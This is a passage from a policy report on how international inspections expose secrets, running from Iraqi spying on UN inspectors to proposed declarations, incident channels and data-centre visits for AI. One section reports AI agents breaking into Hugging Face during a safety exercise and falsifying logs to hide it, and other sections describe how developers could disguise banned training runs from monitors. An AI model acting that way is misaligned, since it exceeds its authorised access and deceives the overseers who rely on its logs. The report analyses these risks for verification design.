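Iraqi agents bugged the hotel rooms, conference rooms and offices that UN inspectors used, tapped their telephones and listened to their radios, according to Tucker (1996), a former UNSCOM inspector, in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the UN had secure telephones by June 1992, but inspectors complained that they still couldn't talk safely in their hotels or with New York. A secure telephone doesn't stop a microphone in the room from picking up the conversation. The American government wanted the UN to set up an office complex near an Iraqi airport, with rooms shielded against bugging.

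The surveillance went well beyond the offices. Iraqi counterintelligence ran more than 40 businesses, including hotels, restaurants and souvenir shops, to collect information on foreigners, according to a post-war American report quoted by The Washington Times (2004). James Phillips (2002) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, writes that Iraqi agents also targeted UNSCOM's field office in Bahrain and UN headquarters in New York.

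Iraq had agents inside UNSCOM too. When Rolf Ekeus, its chairman, went to Jordan in August 1995 to question the defector Hussein Kamel, Kamel recognised Ekeus's interpreter as a spy he had planted, and refused to talk in front of him. Tucker takes the story from the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Kelley, who inspected Iraq for the IAEA, also mentions an incident with an Arabic interpreter in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), as one of several times insiders gave away sensitive information. UNSCOM could not check the experts governments lent it, and in its early days somebody warned Iraq of inspections in advance, according to Global Policy Forum.

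Iraq got some information without spying. Inspectors had to give 15 hours' notice of helicopter flights so that Iraq could stand down its air defences. They named a large block of airspace to disguise the destination, but an official who knew of one sensitive site in that block could guess where the inspectors were going. The inspectors' questions also revealed what they already knew, and UNSCOM learned to hold some of that knowledge back. But Kelley writes that some inspectors showed Iraqi officials maps, drawings and even secret aerial photographs to speed things up. The Iraqis used the maps and drawings to create confusion between the American and Iraqi systems for numbering buildings.

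### What advance warning achieved

The first surprise inspections worked well. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers took calutrons, giant magnets used to enrich uranium, to a barracks and kept an IAEA team out until they had trucked the equipment away. American satellites tracked the trucks, and UNSCOM's headquarters sent the new location to the team over a secure link. The inspectors arrived as the trucks were driving out.

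After 1992 the teams repeatedly found nothing. Tucker blames this partly on Iraqi surveillance, because inspectors sometimes arrived unannounced at a suspect site and found it thoroughly cleaned. A panel of former inspectors later said that only about six of UNSCOM's 260 inspections had surprised the Iraqis. Phillips quotes this figure in a paper arguing that inspections could not disarm Iraq.

These accounts are good evidence that Iraq often knew where the inspectors were going, but weaker evidence that the warnings saved any weapons. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991, which Tucker could not have known in 1996, so many of the later teams would have found nothing even if they had arrived unexpectedly. But Iraq kept a large store of documents until 1995, so the surveillance probably helped it hide more documents than missiles. The inspectors also needed documents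 to establish that the missiles were gone.

Iraq could get the same result by stalling. In March 1996 guards kept a team out of a ministry in Baghdad for 18 hours, and UNSCOM's deputy chairman admitted that any incriminating documents had probably been destroyed by then. But standoffs were visible, and the Security Council condemned Iraq for such delays. A government that knew the target a day ahead could empty the building and then let the inspectors in without delay.

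Iraq also had a defensible reason to watch the inspectors, since some of them worked for American intelligence. Early in 2003 a British government report claimed that Iraqi agents had bugged every room and telephone the inspectors used in Baghdad, though Fox News' *British Report Says Iraq Taps Phones and Rooms of Inspectors* noted that the report gave no supporting documents. If the claim was true, Iraq was spying on the inspectors when it had no stockpiles of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and when, according to Kelley, its officials were working tirelessly to help the nuclear team. Bugging inspectors is therefore poor evidence that a host is hiding weapons.

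Tucker thinks the UN reacted slowly because its staff were used to exchanging information freely. Eventually UNSCOM set up secure areas in Baghdad and New York, restricted the circulation of its reports and had inspectors use call signs instead of names on the radio. None of this would have stopped an interpreter who sat in on the meetings from passing on what was said. When inspections resumed under UNMOVIC, the United States said it had given the inspectors counterintelligence support against Iraqi attempts to penetrate their organisations, according to a CNN transcript (2003).

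### The Russian team in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that states comply with the treaty banning these weapons. On 10 April 2018 four Russians with diplomatic passports flew from Moscow to Amsterdam, where someone from the Russian embassy met them. Three days later they parked a hire car beside the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network and collecting staff log-ins. Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation that afternoon and put the men on a flight home the same day.

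The Dutch government published its evidence that October in the Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. It identified the men as officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. One had kept a receipt for a taxi from a street behind a GRU barracks to the airport. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies", according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The denial is hard to believe, because the Dutch had seized the equipment and the men's photographs of the target.

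It is less certain what the team hoped to find. The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, for which Britain blamed Russia. Dutch officials said it wasn't clear whether the operation was connected, according to the Oman Observer's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russian cyber attack on OPCW*. Russia is a member of the OPCW and receives its official reports, so drafts, staff correspondence and confidential material from other governments would have been more useful to it than documents the organisation was going to circulate anyway.

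The men also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one had researched a laboratory at Spiez that does chemical weapons analysis for the OPCW. The same officer's laptop had been in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017, in a district housing agencies involved in investigating the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. An inspectorate that sends samples or files to outside experts has to worry about those experts' security as well as its own.

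Dutch military intelligence, not the OPCW, caught the team, with help from the Netherlands' civilian intelligence service and from Britain. The minister described this as the duty of a host country. Few international organisations could follow foreign intelligence officers around a city, so an inspectorate depends on the security services of its host country. Its other member states have to trust those services not to read its files themselves.

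### Eavesdropping by friendly governments

The governments that support an inspectorate may spy on it too. In 2004 Clare Short, a former British cabinet minister, claimed that British spies had bugged the office of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general. Richard Butler, who had run UNSCOM after Ekeus, then said that his own calls had been monitored. According to OODA Loop's *Weapons inspectors' phones 'bugged'*, he said he knew this because the people responsible would show him recordings they had made of others, to help him in his job. This is strong evidence that they were recording other people and plausible, though less direct, evidence that they were recording him.

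Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, suspected the United States of spying on him. MacAskill reports in *Blix I was a target too* that a senior member of the Bush administration had shown Blix photographs that Blix insisted could only have been obtained by underhand means. Blix expected surveillance between enemies, but found it unpleasant "between people who cooperate". He offered no proof that Americans had listened to his calls. They would have had an obvious reason to listen, because his reports to the Security Council bore on the case for invading Iraq. The United States was also helping his inspectors guard against Iraqi spies, which would have given its experts some knowledge of how the inspectors protected themselves.

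### One store instead of many

If several rival states inspect one another directly, as the superpowers did at Votkinsk and Magna, each must admit its rivals' officers. A central body with its own staff reduces the fear of spying, because the inspectors answer to the organisation, which need not pass on what they saw. The 1999 UN panel followed this reasoning when it preferred UN employees to experts on loan.

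Confidentiality also gives members something to steal. New START required each government to share its data with the other. If a central body instead collects every state's data and tells members only whether everyone is complying, a spy who gets in can take all the records at once. Each new member adds to what a spy could take, but breaking in remains about as hard.

A secret with two copies is also no safer than the less protected copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that spies have a 1% chance each year of stealing a certain record from a state, and that the state gives a copy to an inspectorate where the chance is 5%. The total risk rises to about 6%, and even perfect security at home would only reduce it to 5%. For a careless member whose own risk was 10%, the same copy raises the total to about 14.5%. The best-protected state therefore sees the largest proportional increase in risk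 when it joins. If the inspectorate matched that state's 1%, the state's total risk would be about 2%, which it might accept. So an inspectorate needs to protect a secret about as well as its most careful member does, though a record of little value needs much less protection.

States that doubt an inspectorate's security withhold intelligence from it. Governments showed UNSCOM's chairman and chief inspectors satellite photographs, but its staff could not keep them for analysis because the images' resolution was secret. The concern was reasonable, since the United States had given Iraq satellite imagery during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. Tucker writes that Iraqi officials learned from it what American satellites could see and used that knowledge to hide weapons plants. UNSCOM relied instead on U-2 flights, whose film its analysts could keep.

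The clearest case is Libya, which had drawings and instructions for a nuclear bomb when it gave up its nuclear programme in late 2003. The IAEA's head first wanted them destroyed immediately, then agreed that they were evidence and should go to a state that already had nuclear weapons. Kelley, who took part in the Libyan inspections, says everyone agreed that the agency should not store the documents, given its "primitive sense of security". Only two inspectors, both cleared by nuclear-armed governments, worked on the weapon question. The agency avoided the danger of storing the documents, but it had to leave the central evidence in the case with one of its members.

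Better locks would solve only part of the problem, since inspectorates also have to decide whom to hire. Kelley calls the lack of vetting and security clearances a weakness of the UN system. Phillips wanted inspectors on loan from national governments, partly because he thought UN staff would leak to Iraq. But officials on loan are also best placed to spy for their own governments, as the American operatives at UNSCOM did. Kelley proposes a standby group of cleared inspectors, recruited from the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. This would keep bomb designs from spreading, but the states under inspection would have to trust the intelligence services of those five. An organisation could vet its own staff, but it would need background information that only the applicants' governments are likely to have.

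### What an AI inspectorate would hold

An international inspectorate for AI would collect at least some of these records, depending on the agreement:

| Record | Why someone would steal it |
|---|---|
| Sites and numbers of chips | To plan attacks, or estimate how much compute a rival could mobilise |
| Notices of large training runs | To learn when a rival expects a stronger model |
| Results of model evaluations | To learn which dangerous tasks a model can do and how testers elicited them |
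| Incident reports | To find weaknesses that the developer has not fixed |
| Staff lists and interview notes | To choose people to recruit or threaten |
| Planned inspections and current suspicions | To clear a site in time |

The inspected state would most want advance warning of an inspection. Iraq needed trucks to move its calutrons, whereas a laboratory could stop a forbidden training run and delete its logs without moving anything. The chips would still be there, but inspectors could not tell from the chips alone what they had been computing. A few hours' warning could therefore be more useful to a dishonest AI developer than it was to Iraq.

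Rival states and companies would want the other records, since even dull ones can reveal a lot when combined. Kelley says that some of the best information on Iraq's nuclear programme came from its safety department, whose reports on supplying firefighting equipment covered every site. An AI inspectorate's files on power, cooling and maintenance could likewise help an analyst find computing sites that a government did not want to disclose.

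Evaluation results would also interest criminals and terrorists, who have little use for an inventory of missiles. A list of prompts that got a model to help with a cyberattack would be useful to anyone with access to that model until the developer fixed the problem. The inspectorate would hold such lists for several developers.

Stolen weights would be worse still. The Libyan drawings could not give anyone a bomb without enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model, and could copy the weights at almost no cost. A government with the strongest model would have good reason not to let any international body keep the weights, even one guarded as well as the government's own laboratories.

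## Declaring AI computing power and incidents

Governments would write many of an AI inspectorate's records themselves, in the form of declarations, as the superpowers wrote the INF data memorandum. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans, has published a detailed proposal for such declarations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to ban large training runs. They admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

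### What governments would declare

The draft measures computing power against the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs 990 trillion operations a second. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place, or on one fast network, would have to keep the chips at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would send the coalition's technical body a register of these clusters, giving the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

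The register doesn't cover electricity use. Scher and colleagues treat power consumption as a clue that could help members find undeclared chips, along with supply-chain records, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

A government would also have to report every training run above 10²² operations before it began. Sixteen H100s at full speed would reach that threshold in about a week. The report would include all the code and training data and an estimate of the total operations. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Inspectors could read the code and data only under supervision and could not take storage devices away. But the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training, and it would pass information about declared runs to Washington and Beijing.

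These reports would reveal less under this treaty than under a milder one. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list, so the code should contain few new methods, and the permitted models would be fairly weak, though the data could still include trade secrets or classified material. If a treaty let companies keep developing their best models, the same reports would reveal their most valuable work. That treaty would have to require less, perhaps only notice of each run and records of how much the chips had computed.

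### What a rival can work out from one site

Suppose a country declares a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or roughly the speed of an H100. Suppose it also declares that training runs there achieve 35% of the chips' peak speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time the site can perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

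This is the largest training run the site could finish in a quarter. The same figures tell a rival how long smaller runs would take:

| Size of run (operations) | Time on the whole site |
|---|---|
| 10²², which the draft treaty would require governments to report | Under 5 minutes |
| 10²⁴, the most it would allow | About 8 hours |
| 3 × 10²⁴, as for DeepSeek-V3 | About a day |
| 10²⁶ | About 33 days |

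If the country then gives notice of a training run of 10²⁶ operations starting on 1 March, its rival can expect a new model in early April. If the run takes until May, the rival can infer that many chips failed or that the site was also doing something else.

The rival can also estimate how much capacity the country could redirect in an emergency. If 40,000 of the chips train models and the other 60,000 answer customers' queries, the country could multiply its training capacity by two and a half by cutting off the customers.

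The 35% training efficiency may be the most revealing number in the declaration. Analysts can estimate how many chips a site has from its size and power supply, but efficiency is harder to see from outside. If they knew only that it was between 20% and 50%, their estimate for the quarter would range from 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. The figure also indicates how good the engineers are, since keeping 100,000 chips busy on one task is difficult.

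A register that governments update every 90 days gives little warning, because this site could start and finish a 10²⁶ run between two updates. Daley argues that detecting a banned run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning, so he wants chips or data centres to report during training. Such reports would protect the other side better, but would also give that side a running record of the laboratory's work.

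### What a series of reports adds

A sequence of reports may reveal when a laboratory is trying out ideas and when it is carrying out a large run, even if each report gives only total chip use. Chip use rises and falls while researchers try out ideas, because many short jobs start and stop. A single large run keeps it high and steady for weeks. If the last three steady periods each ended about ten weeks before the laboratory released a model, a rival could predict the next release from the end of the fourth.

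Other information could narrow the estimate. Daley mentions power consumption, satellite images, hiring, publications and the movement of supplies. A company that advertises for sales staff just after a long run ends probably expects to have a product to sell.

Declared outages would show a rival where the system is weak. If a site lost a third of its chips in every heatwave, its cooling would probably be inadequate, and a saboteur would know when to strike. Outages across many sites would show how far the country could rely on its computing base in a crisis.

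Daley presents these inferences as possibilities and gives no example of anyone predicting a release this way. Companies hold back finished models, and several teams often share the same chips, so real records would be harder to interpret than the invented ones here. But the rival could keep the records and re-examine them after each release, when it knew what the laboratory had been doing.

### How much is already known

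A register would add little information about where the largest sites are. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know the locations of large AI data centres. In the United States, analysts can also check building permits and company announcements against satellite images.

A register would add more about what is inside the buildings and about smaller clusters. A cluster only slightly above the draft's limit would fit in an ordinary office building, where it would not stand out in satellite images. A complete register would also assure a rival that there was nothing else to find, as with missile bases.

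Satellites can photograph Chinese data centres as easily as American ones, but foreigners probably have fewer public documents on what the Chinese ones contain. A Chinese register would therefore probably reveal more to Washington than an American one would to Beijing. In 1951, the CIA expected a similar imbalance from inspections of the Soviet Union.

China would also have to worry about US restrictions on selling it advanced chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could buy under licence because they were building up their own supply, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". A register listing chips by type would show whether he was right. Serial numbers could help investigators find out who had sold China any smuggled chips.

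Chinese firms also rent computing power abroad. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on these rentals too on 16 November. A Chinese declaration that left out rented chips would understate what Chinese developers could train, but one that included them would show Washington which foreign data centres to cut off. An honest declaration could therefore hurt China even if nobody attacked a data centre.

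The possibility of an attack still matters, because a data centre can't be moved in a crisis as a mobile missile can. Scher and colleagues consider this vulnerability partly an advantage. Their draft treaty would concentrate chips at fewer sites, which they argue would make the chips easier to disable if a government broke the treaty. They expect this threat to discourage cheating.

Concentrating chips is worse for a host government than only listing them, because a single strike could then destroy more of them. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that makes the security requirement harder to meet. A government might accept this risk if its rival was equally exposed, but one with far fewer chips might fear losing all of them at once.

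### Daley's feedback loop

Daley tests his argument on a less demanding agreement than the draft treaty. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations on covered chips and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not limit the size of the runs. Companies would keep records that are hard to alter unnoticed, and a jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

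Declarations would give each side warning. If neither knows what the other is training, both may spend heavily to guard against a surprise. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither government expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that thought it was about to win for good would have no reason to warn its rival.

He then describes how fear of espionage could undermine the agreement. A government worried about what its rival might infer releases less data, which leaves the rival less certain that the government is complying. Better analysis can restore some of that certainty, but it also makes it harder for the first government to know what its data reveals, so that government assumes the worst. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country cite the remaining doubt to demand stricter monitoring. Their government asks for more access, which makes the first government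 more worried about espionage.

According to Daley, a better monitor can make agreement less likely. Vaynman argues that a host can't easily learn what the other side's software will extract from an inspection. Daley goes further, arguing that the host's reaction also changes what the monitor asks for next.

Iraq in the late 1990s is the closest historical parallel, because its obstruction led inspectors to ask for more access. The two sides at Votkinsk settled their dispute over the X-ray machine within weeks, but both governments wanted the treaty to work, whereas in Iraq Washington wanted Saddam removed from power. Neither case shows how such a dispute would go if the monitor could keep reanalysing old data with better software.

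Daley doesn't estimate how strongly each step affects the next, and the loop may die out. If every restriction led to a new demand only half as large as the last, the demands would soon be too small to matter. He hopes to slow the loop by having the two sides test possible ways of cheating together, under assumptions agreed beforehand. A government that wanted more access would then have to show that a method of evasion worked rather than only describe one.

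### Whether a coarse declaration would avoid the problem

A government could reveal much less by declaring only whether it had carried out any training run above a threshold in the past quarter. This would not reveal how efficient its engineers were or where its sites were weak, but the pattern of declarations over time would still show roughly how often it trained a large model.

Checking a "no" can require a very thorough inspection, even though the declaration itself is short. The site in the example can perform 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in a quarter. If the threshold is 10²⁶, the monitor has to account for at least 63% of the site's capacity, so that the rest is too small to hide a banned run. The site could also spread the run over a year, and the monitor would then have to account for about 91%.

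The share would also rise over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering models of the same ability, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁶ to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. To catch a cheat who spread the training run over a year, the monitor would then need to account for about 99% of the site's work. If the governments left the threshold where it was, they would receive no warning of increasingly capable models.

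Some AI systems also become more capable without a new training run, by computing for longer when they answer a question. Daley therefore regards training compute as a workable warning sign for now, not a permanent measure of what AI can do.

The objection still has some force. A high threshold needs less monitoring than a low one, and two governments that only wanted to avoid a large surprise could tolerate considerable uncertainty. If both trusted the hardware, they could also use chips that confirm how much computing they have done without revealing what they computed. But a coarse declaration with no checks would reassure a government only if it already mostly believed its rival.

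### Telling a rival about an accident

Governments could also tell each other when an AI system does something dangerous. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents were built with OpenAI models and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

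If an American company's agents got into a Chinese hospital network in the same way, a useful warning to Beijing would say which network they had entered and how to shut them out. It would also reveal that the company had agents capable of the break-in, perhaps running on an unreleased model. And it would describe the security flaw they had used, which other attackers could exploit until the hospital fixed it.

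Chinese officials would then want to know whether the break-in was deliberate. The American government could say it was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. The agents' instructions and a log of their actions would be much better evidence. But the same records would also reveal what tools the laboratory gave its agents, what the model could do and how closely staff had been watching. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

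If Chinese officials replied that the agents had reached the hospital's patient records but not its power supply, they would also be revealing information about their own defences. They might prefer to say nothing and fix the network themselves.

Missile launch notices are an imperfect precedent. Russia promised to keep sending them to the United States after it suspended New START, which suggests that a narrow notification channel can survive when inspections don't. But American satellites can detect a launch anyway, so a notice reveals little, and Washington would know if Russia failed to send one. A government might never learn of an accident inside a foreign AI laboratory, so the country where it happened would reveal more by reporting it and risk less by keeping quiet.

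Beijing already learns about some American accidents from the news. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, so a confidential notice about this would add only the details that OpenAI left out. A notice would give away more if the company had kept the accident secret, especially if the accident involved a new model.

### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up such a channel. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The two sides proposed to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Before the leaders' summit in Washington that week, Bessent said the talks had covered agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups (news site Arab48, 2026).

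After the summit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". China's State Council published nearly the same sentence but used "AI", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments also set up a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

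The announcement left out most of the details that would determine how much the channel reveals. The White House didn't say which agencies would run it or what kinds of incident it would cover, according to Arab48. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet, noted that it was also unclear what information each side would share.

Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about which incidents were likely to count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a notice when an agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

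Chan's threshold would produce fewer reports. It would also reveal less, because much of the damage would already be public by the time a hospital had shut down. Triolo's would give earlier warning but could require a government to report a break-in that nobody else had noticed. He said that how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

The details were still unsettled when Trump met President Xi Jinping again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, published that day in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reported that the governments were expected to define them in the following days. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both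 leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

Triolo also thought that both countries would first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. In the United States, six technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the accord's next milestones, which the White House announced on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to announce a process for stopping their models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. The milestones don't mention reporting accidents to the government, so Washington might sometimes learn of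 one from the press, at the same time as Beijing.

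## Visits to AI data centres and laboratories

If a government declares 100,000 chips at a site, its rival can check the figure by sending people to count them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the treaty to ban large training runs, argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Engineers might build chips that report their location so securely that even a government couldn't fake it, but in late 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought such chips were at least two years away. Inspectors could start almost immediately, according to MIRI's plain-language *Summary* from March 2026.

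They propose several kinds of inspection:

| What inspectors would do | Estimated time to set up | Would they see code? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the identity and number of chips | Under 1 year | No |
| Watch the chips through their own cameras | Under 1 year | No |
| Monitor what enters and leaves the site | Under 2 years | No |
| Compare power use with the declared chips | 1–2 years | No |
| Check that groups of chips have only slow links to one another | 1–2 years | No |
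| Read the developer's code | 1–2 years | Yes |
| Audit the site's security | 1–4 years | No |
| Rerun part of a training run in a data centre both sides trust | 1–6 years | Only inside that data centre |

Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of these estimates, which assume that governments worldwide are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

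Their claim is strongest for counting chips. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and when the technology for that is missing, the usual substitute is to let inspectors read code. Scher and Thiergart write that the code contains a model's weights and design, and that in some futures it could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Access to code can therefore make up for missing technology, but it exposes more of the host's secrets.

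The check on links between chips is the main exception. Thousands of chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, while a few dozen can answer users' questions on their own. Inspectors could confirm that a site's chips sit in groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between the groups. They would need to see the network equipment but no code. Limiting connections this way would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video, and better methods of training across slow connections could make the limit ineffective.

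### From the request to the records

A request for a visit tells the host which site the inspectors want to see. Many data centres rent space to several customers, so the inspectors may also enter a building that holds a bank's or a ministry's computers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. That would protect most businesses, but Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could link sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for one large run. Inspectors would then have to visit many more places. By comparison, Scher and colleagues report that the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years of START I.

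To show that nobody can remove chips unrecorded, the host lets inspectors see its fences, doors and guards, and this information would also help a thief or saboteur. Inspectors stationed at the gate, as the Americans were at Votkinsk, would also see deliveries. They could learn who supplies the chips and cooling equipment, when a new generation of hardware arrives and how often parts fail. Auditing the site's security is even more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart think it may be easy to show that thieves can't carry off the chips, but much harder to show that spies can't copy the model weights. An auditor who tested the protection of the weights properly would learn where the defences were weakest.

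Inspectors in the machine hall can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If the host has secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To identify the chips, they would need something better than ordinary serial numbers, which a determined government could fake.

A random sample can't reveal chips that the host never declared, but inspectors could look for them by comparing the site's power use with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so an error of 5% would leave room for about 5,000 hidden chips. The expected power use is harder to estimate if the site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers.

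Inspectors who walk through the hall can see the types of chip and the layout of the network, which may suggest how the company divides its models among the chips. The host can cover the cables if the agreement only limits the number of chips, but if it limits the links between chips, the host has to show the layout to prove compliance.

In the control room, inspectors would try to learn what the chips are computing. The simplest evidence is a list of jobs, with the time and number of chips each one used, but a developer could split one banned run into many innocent-looking entries. Power readings are also weak evidence, because a developer could disguise training as ordinary use by slowing it down, for example by 20%. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors read the code of a permitted job once, while recording the power it draws. On later visits they would check only that the power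 still matches. This would reduce how often inspectors see the code, but they would probably need to read it again each time the developer changed its software. The control room's screens may also show project names, customers and failure rates.

Inspectors could then ask the staff to explain anything odd. Interviews need little preparation, and inconsistent answers may expose a violation, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the value of interviews depends on how well people can lie. An engineer who answers honestly may have to describe an unpublished method to explain why a long job isn't a banned training run, and in doing so show a rival whom to recruit.

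The documents give inspectors the best proof but also expose the most. A full record of a training run includes the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way, so that someone else can repeat parts of the run and compare the results. Anyone who took the whole record would have the model. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow it to be opened only in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak, which might take years to build. Until then, inspectors would have to use either job lists, which a government can fake, or records that give the model away.

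### Why laboratories are harder than data centres

Researchers can work far from the chips and send jobs over a network, so a government can let inspectors into the data centre but not the laboratory. Inspectors can count the hardware there without learning how researchers use it.

A laboratory's main secrets are ideas, such as a cheaper way to train a model or the knowledge that a promising approach has failed. A researcher can reveal one in a few sentences at lunch, and a visitor can read one off a whiteboard. These ideas can greatly reduce the hardware a rival needs. If methods improve threefold each year, a rival who learned a year's improvements could do with about 33,000 chips what used to take 100,000.

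Laboratories also offer inspectors less physical evidence than data centres. Inspectors can see whether a room contains chips, but researchers could be using a forbidden method without mentioning it. To look for such a method, inspectors would have to read research notes and ask people what they were working on. They would also need enough expertise to recognise it, so they would understand any permitted secrets they came across.

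An agreement can avoid most of the intelligence risk of laboratory visits by limiting chips or the size of training runs, which inspectors can check mainly at data centres. The MIRI draft treaty also restricts research methods, and those restrictions would be much harder to verify without visiting laboratories.

### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why states can agree to inspect some technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely to be sure nobody is cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

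The peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But the technology has few uses and is separate from a country's other activities, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about the host's army. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would use IAEA visits for industrial espionage, but they didn't mention any danger to military forces outside the nuclear programme. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

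When a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which agreements fail. They placed five of the 24 weapons technologies they classified in this zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology, some only after a certain date. Of the five, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments have serious trouble verifying.

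The talks on anti-satellite weapons show how such negotiations fail. In 1978 the United States set out to ban these weapons. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle in the ban, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle wasn't a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Inspections might have settled the question, but by then American forces depended on satellites for much of their ordinary work. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that what inspectors learned could create an unacceptable risk.

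Vaynman and Volpe's list covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them but not components such as microprocessors, so it excludes AI data centres. Data centres would probably score badly on both variables. The same chips can train a model to read X-rays or to pick out targets, and a site can switch between the two by loading different software. If a data centre serves a hospital and an army on neighbouring racks, inspectors checking one user's racks will walk past the other's.

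Negotiators can improve on this by limiting every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so that inspectors do not have to decide whether a run is military. Inspectors would instead have to tell training from ordinary use, which is difficult but at least a technical question. Governments could also reduce integration by moving the chips covered by an agreement into separate buildings, much as the draft treaty would gather them at declared sites.

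Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. In 1962 American intelligence could find the main Soviet space launch sites, but the same boosters and facilities also served the missile programme. By 1971 the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. Vaynman and Volpe think this change did more than better satellites to solve the problem of telling missiles from space rockets, which had held up the missile talks of 1964. The change came as the Soviet Union pursued its own military and space goals. AI developers have less reason to keep military and civilian computing apart, because sharing chips between the two keeps the chips in use.

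The theory is a useful guide, though its evidence for the dead zone is thin. The evidence covers only five technologies, which Vaynman and Volpe classified themselves, and they accept that politics also affects whether states agree.

### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

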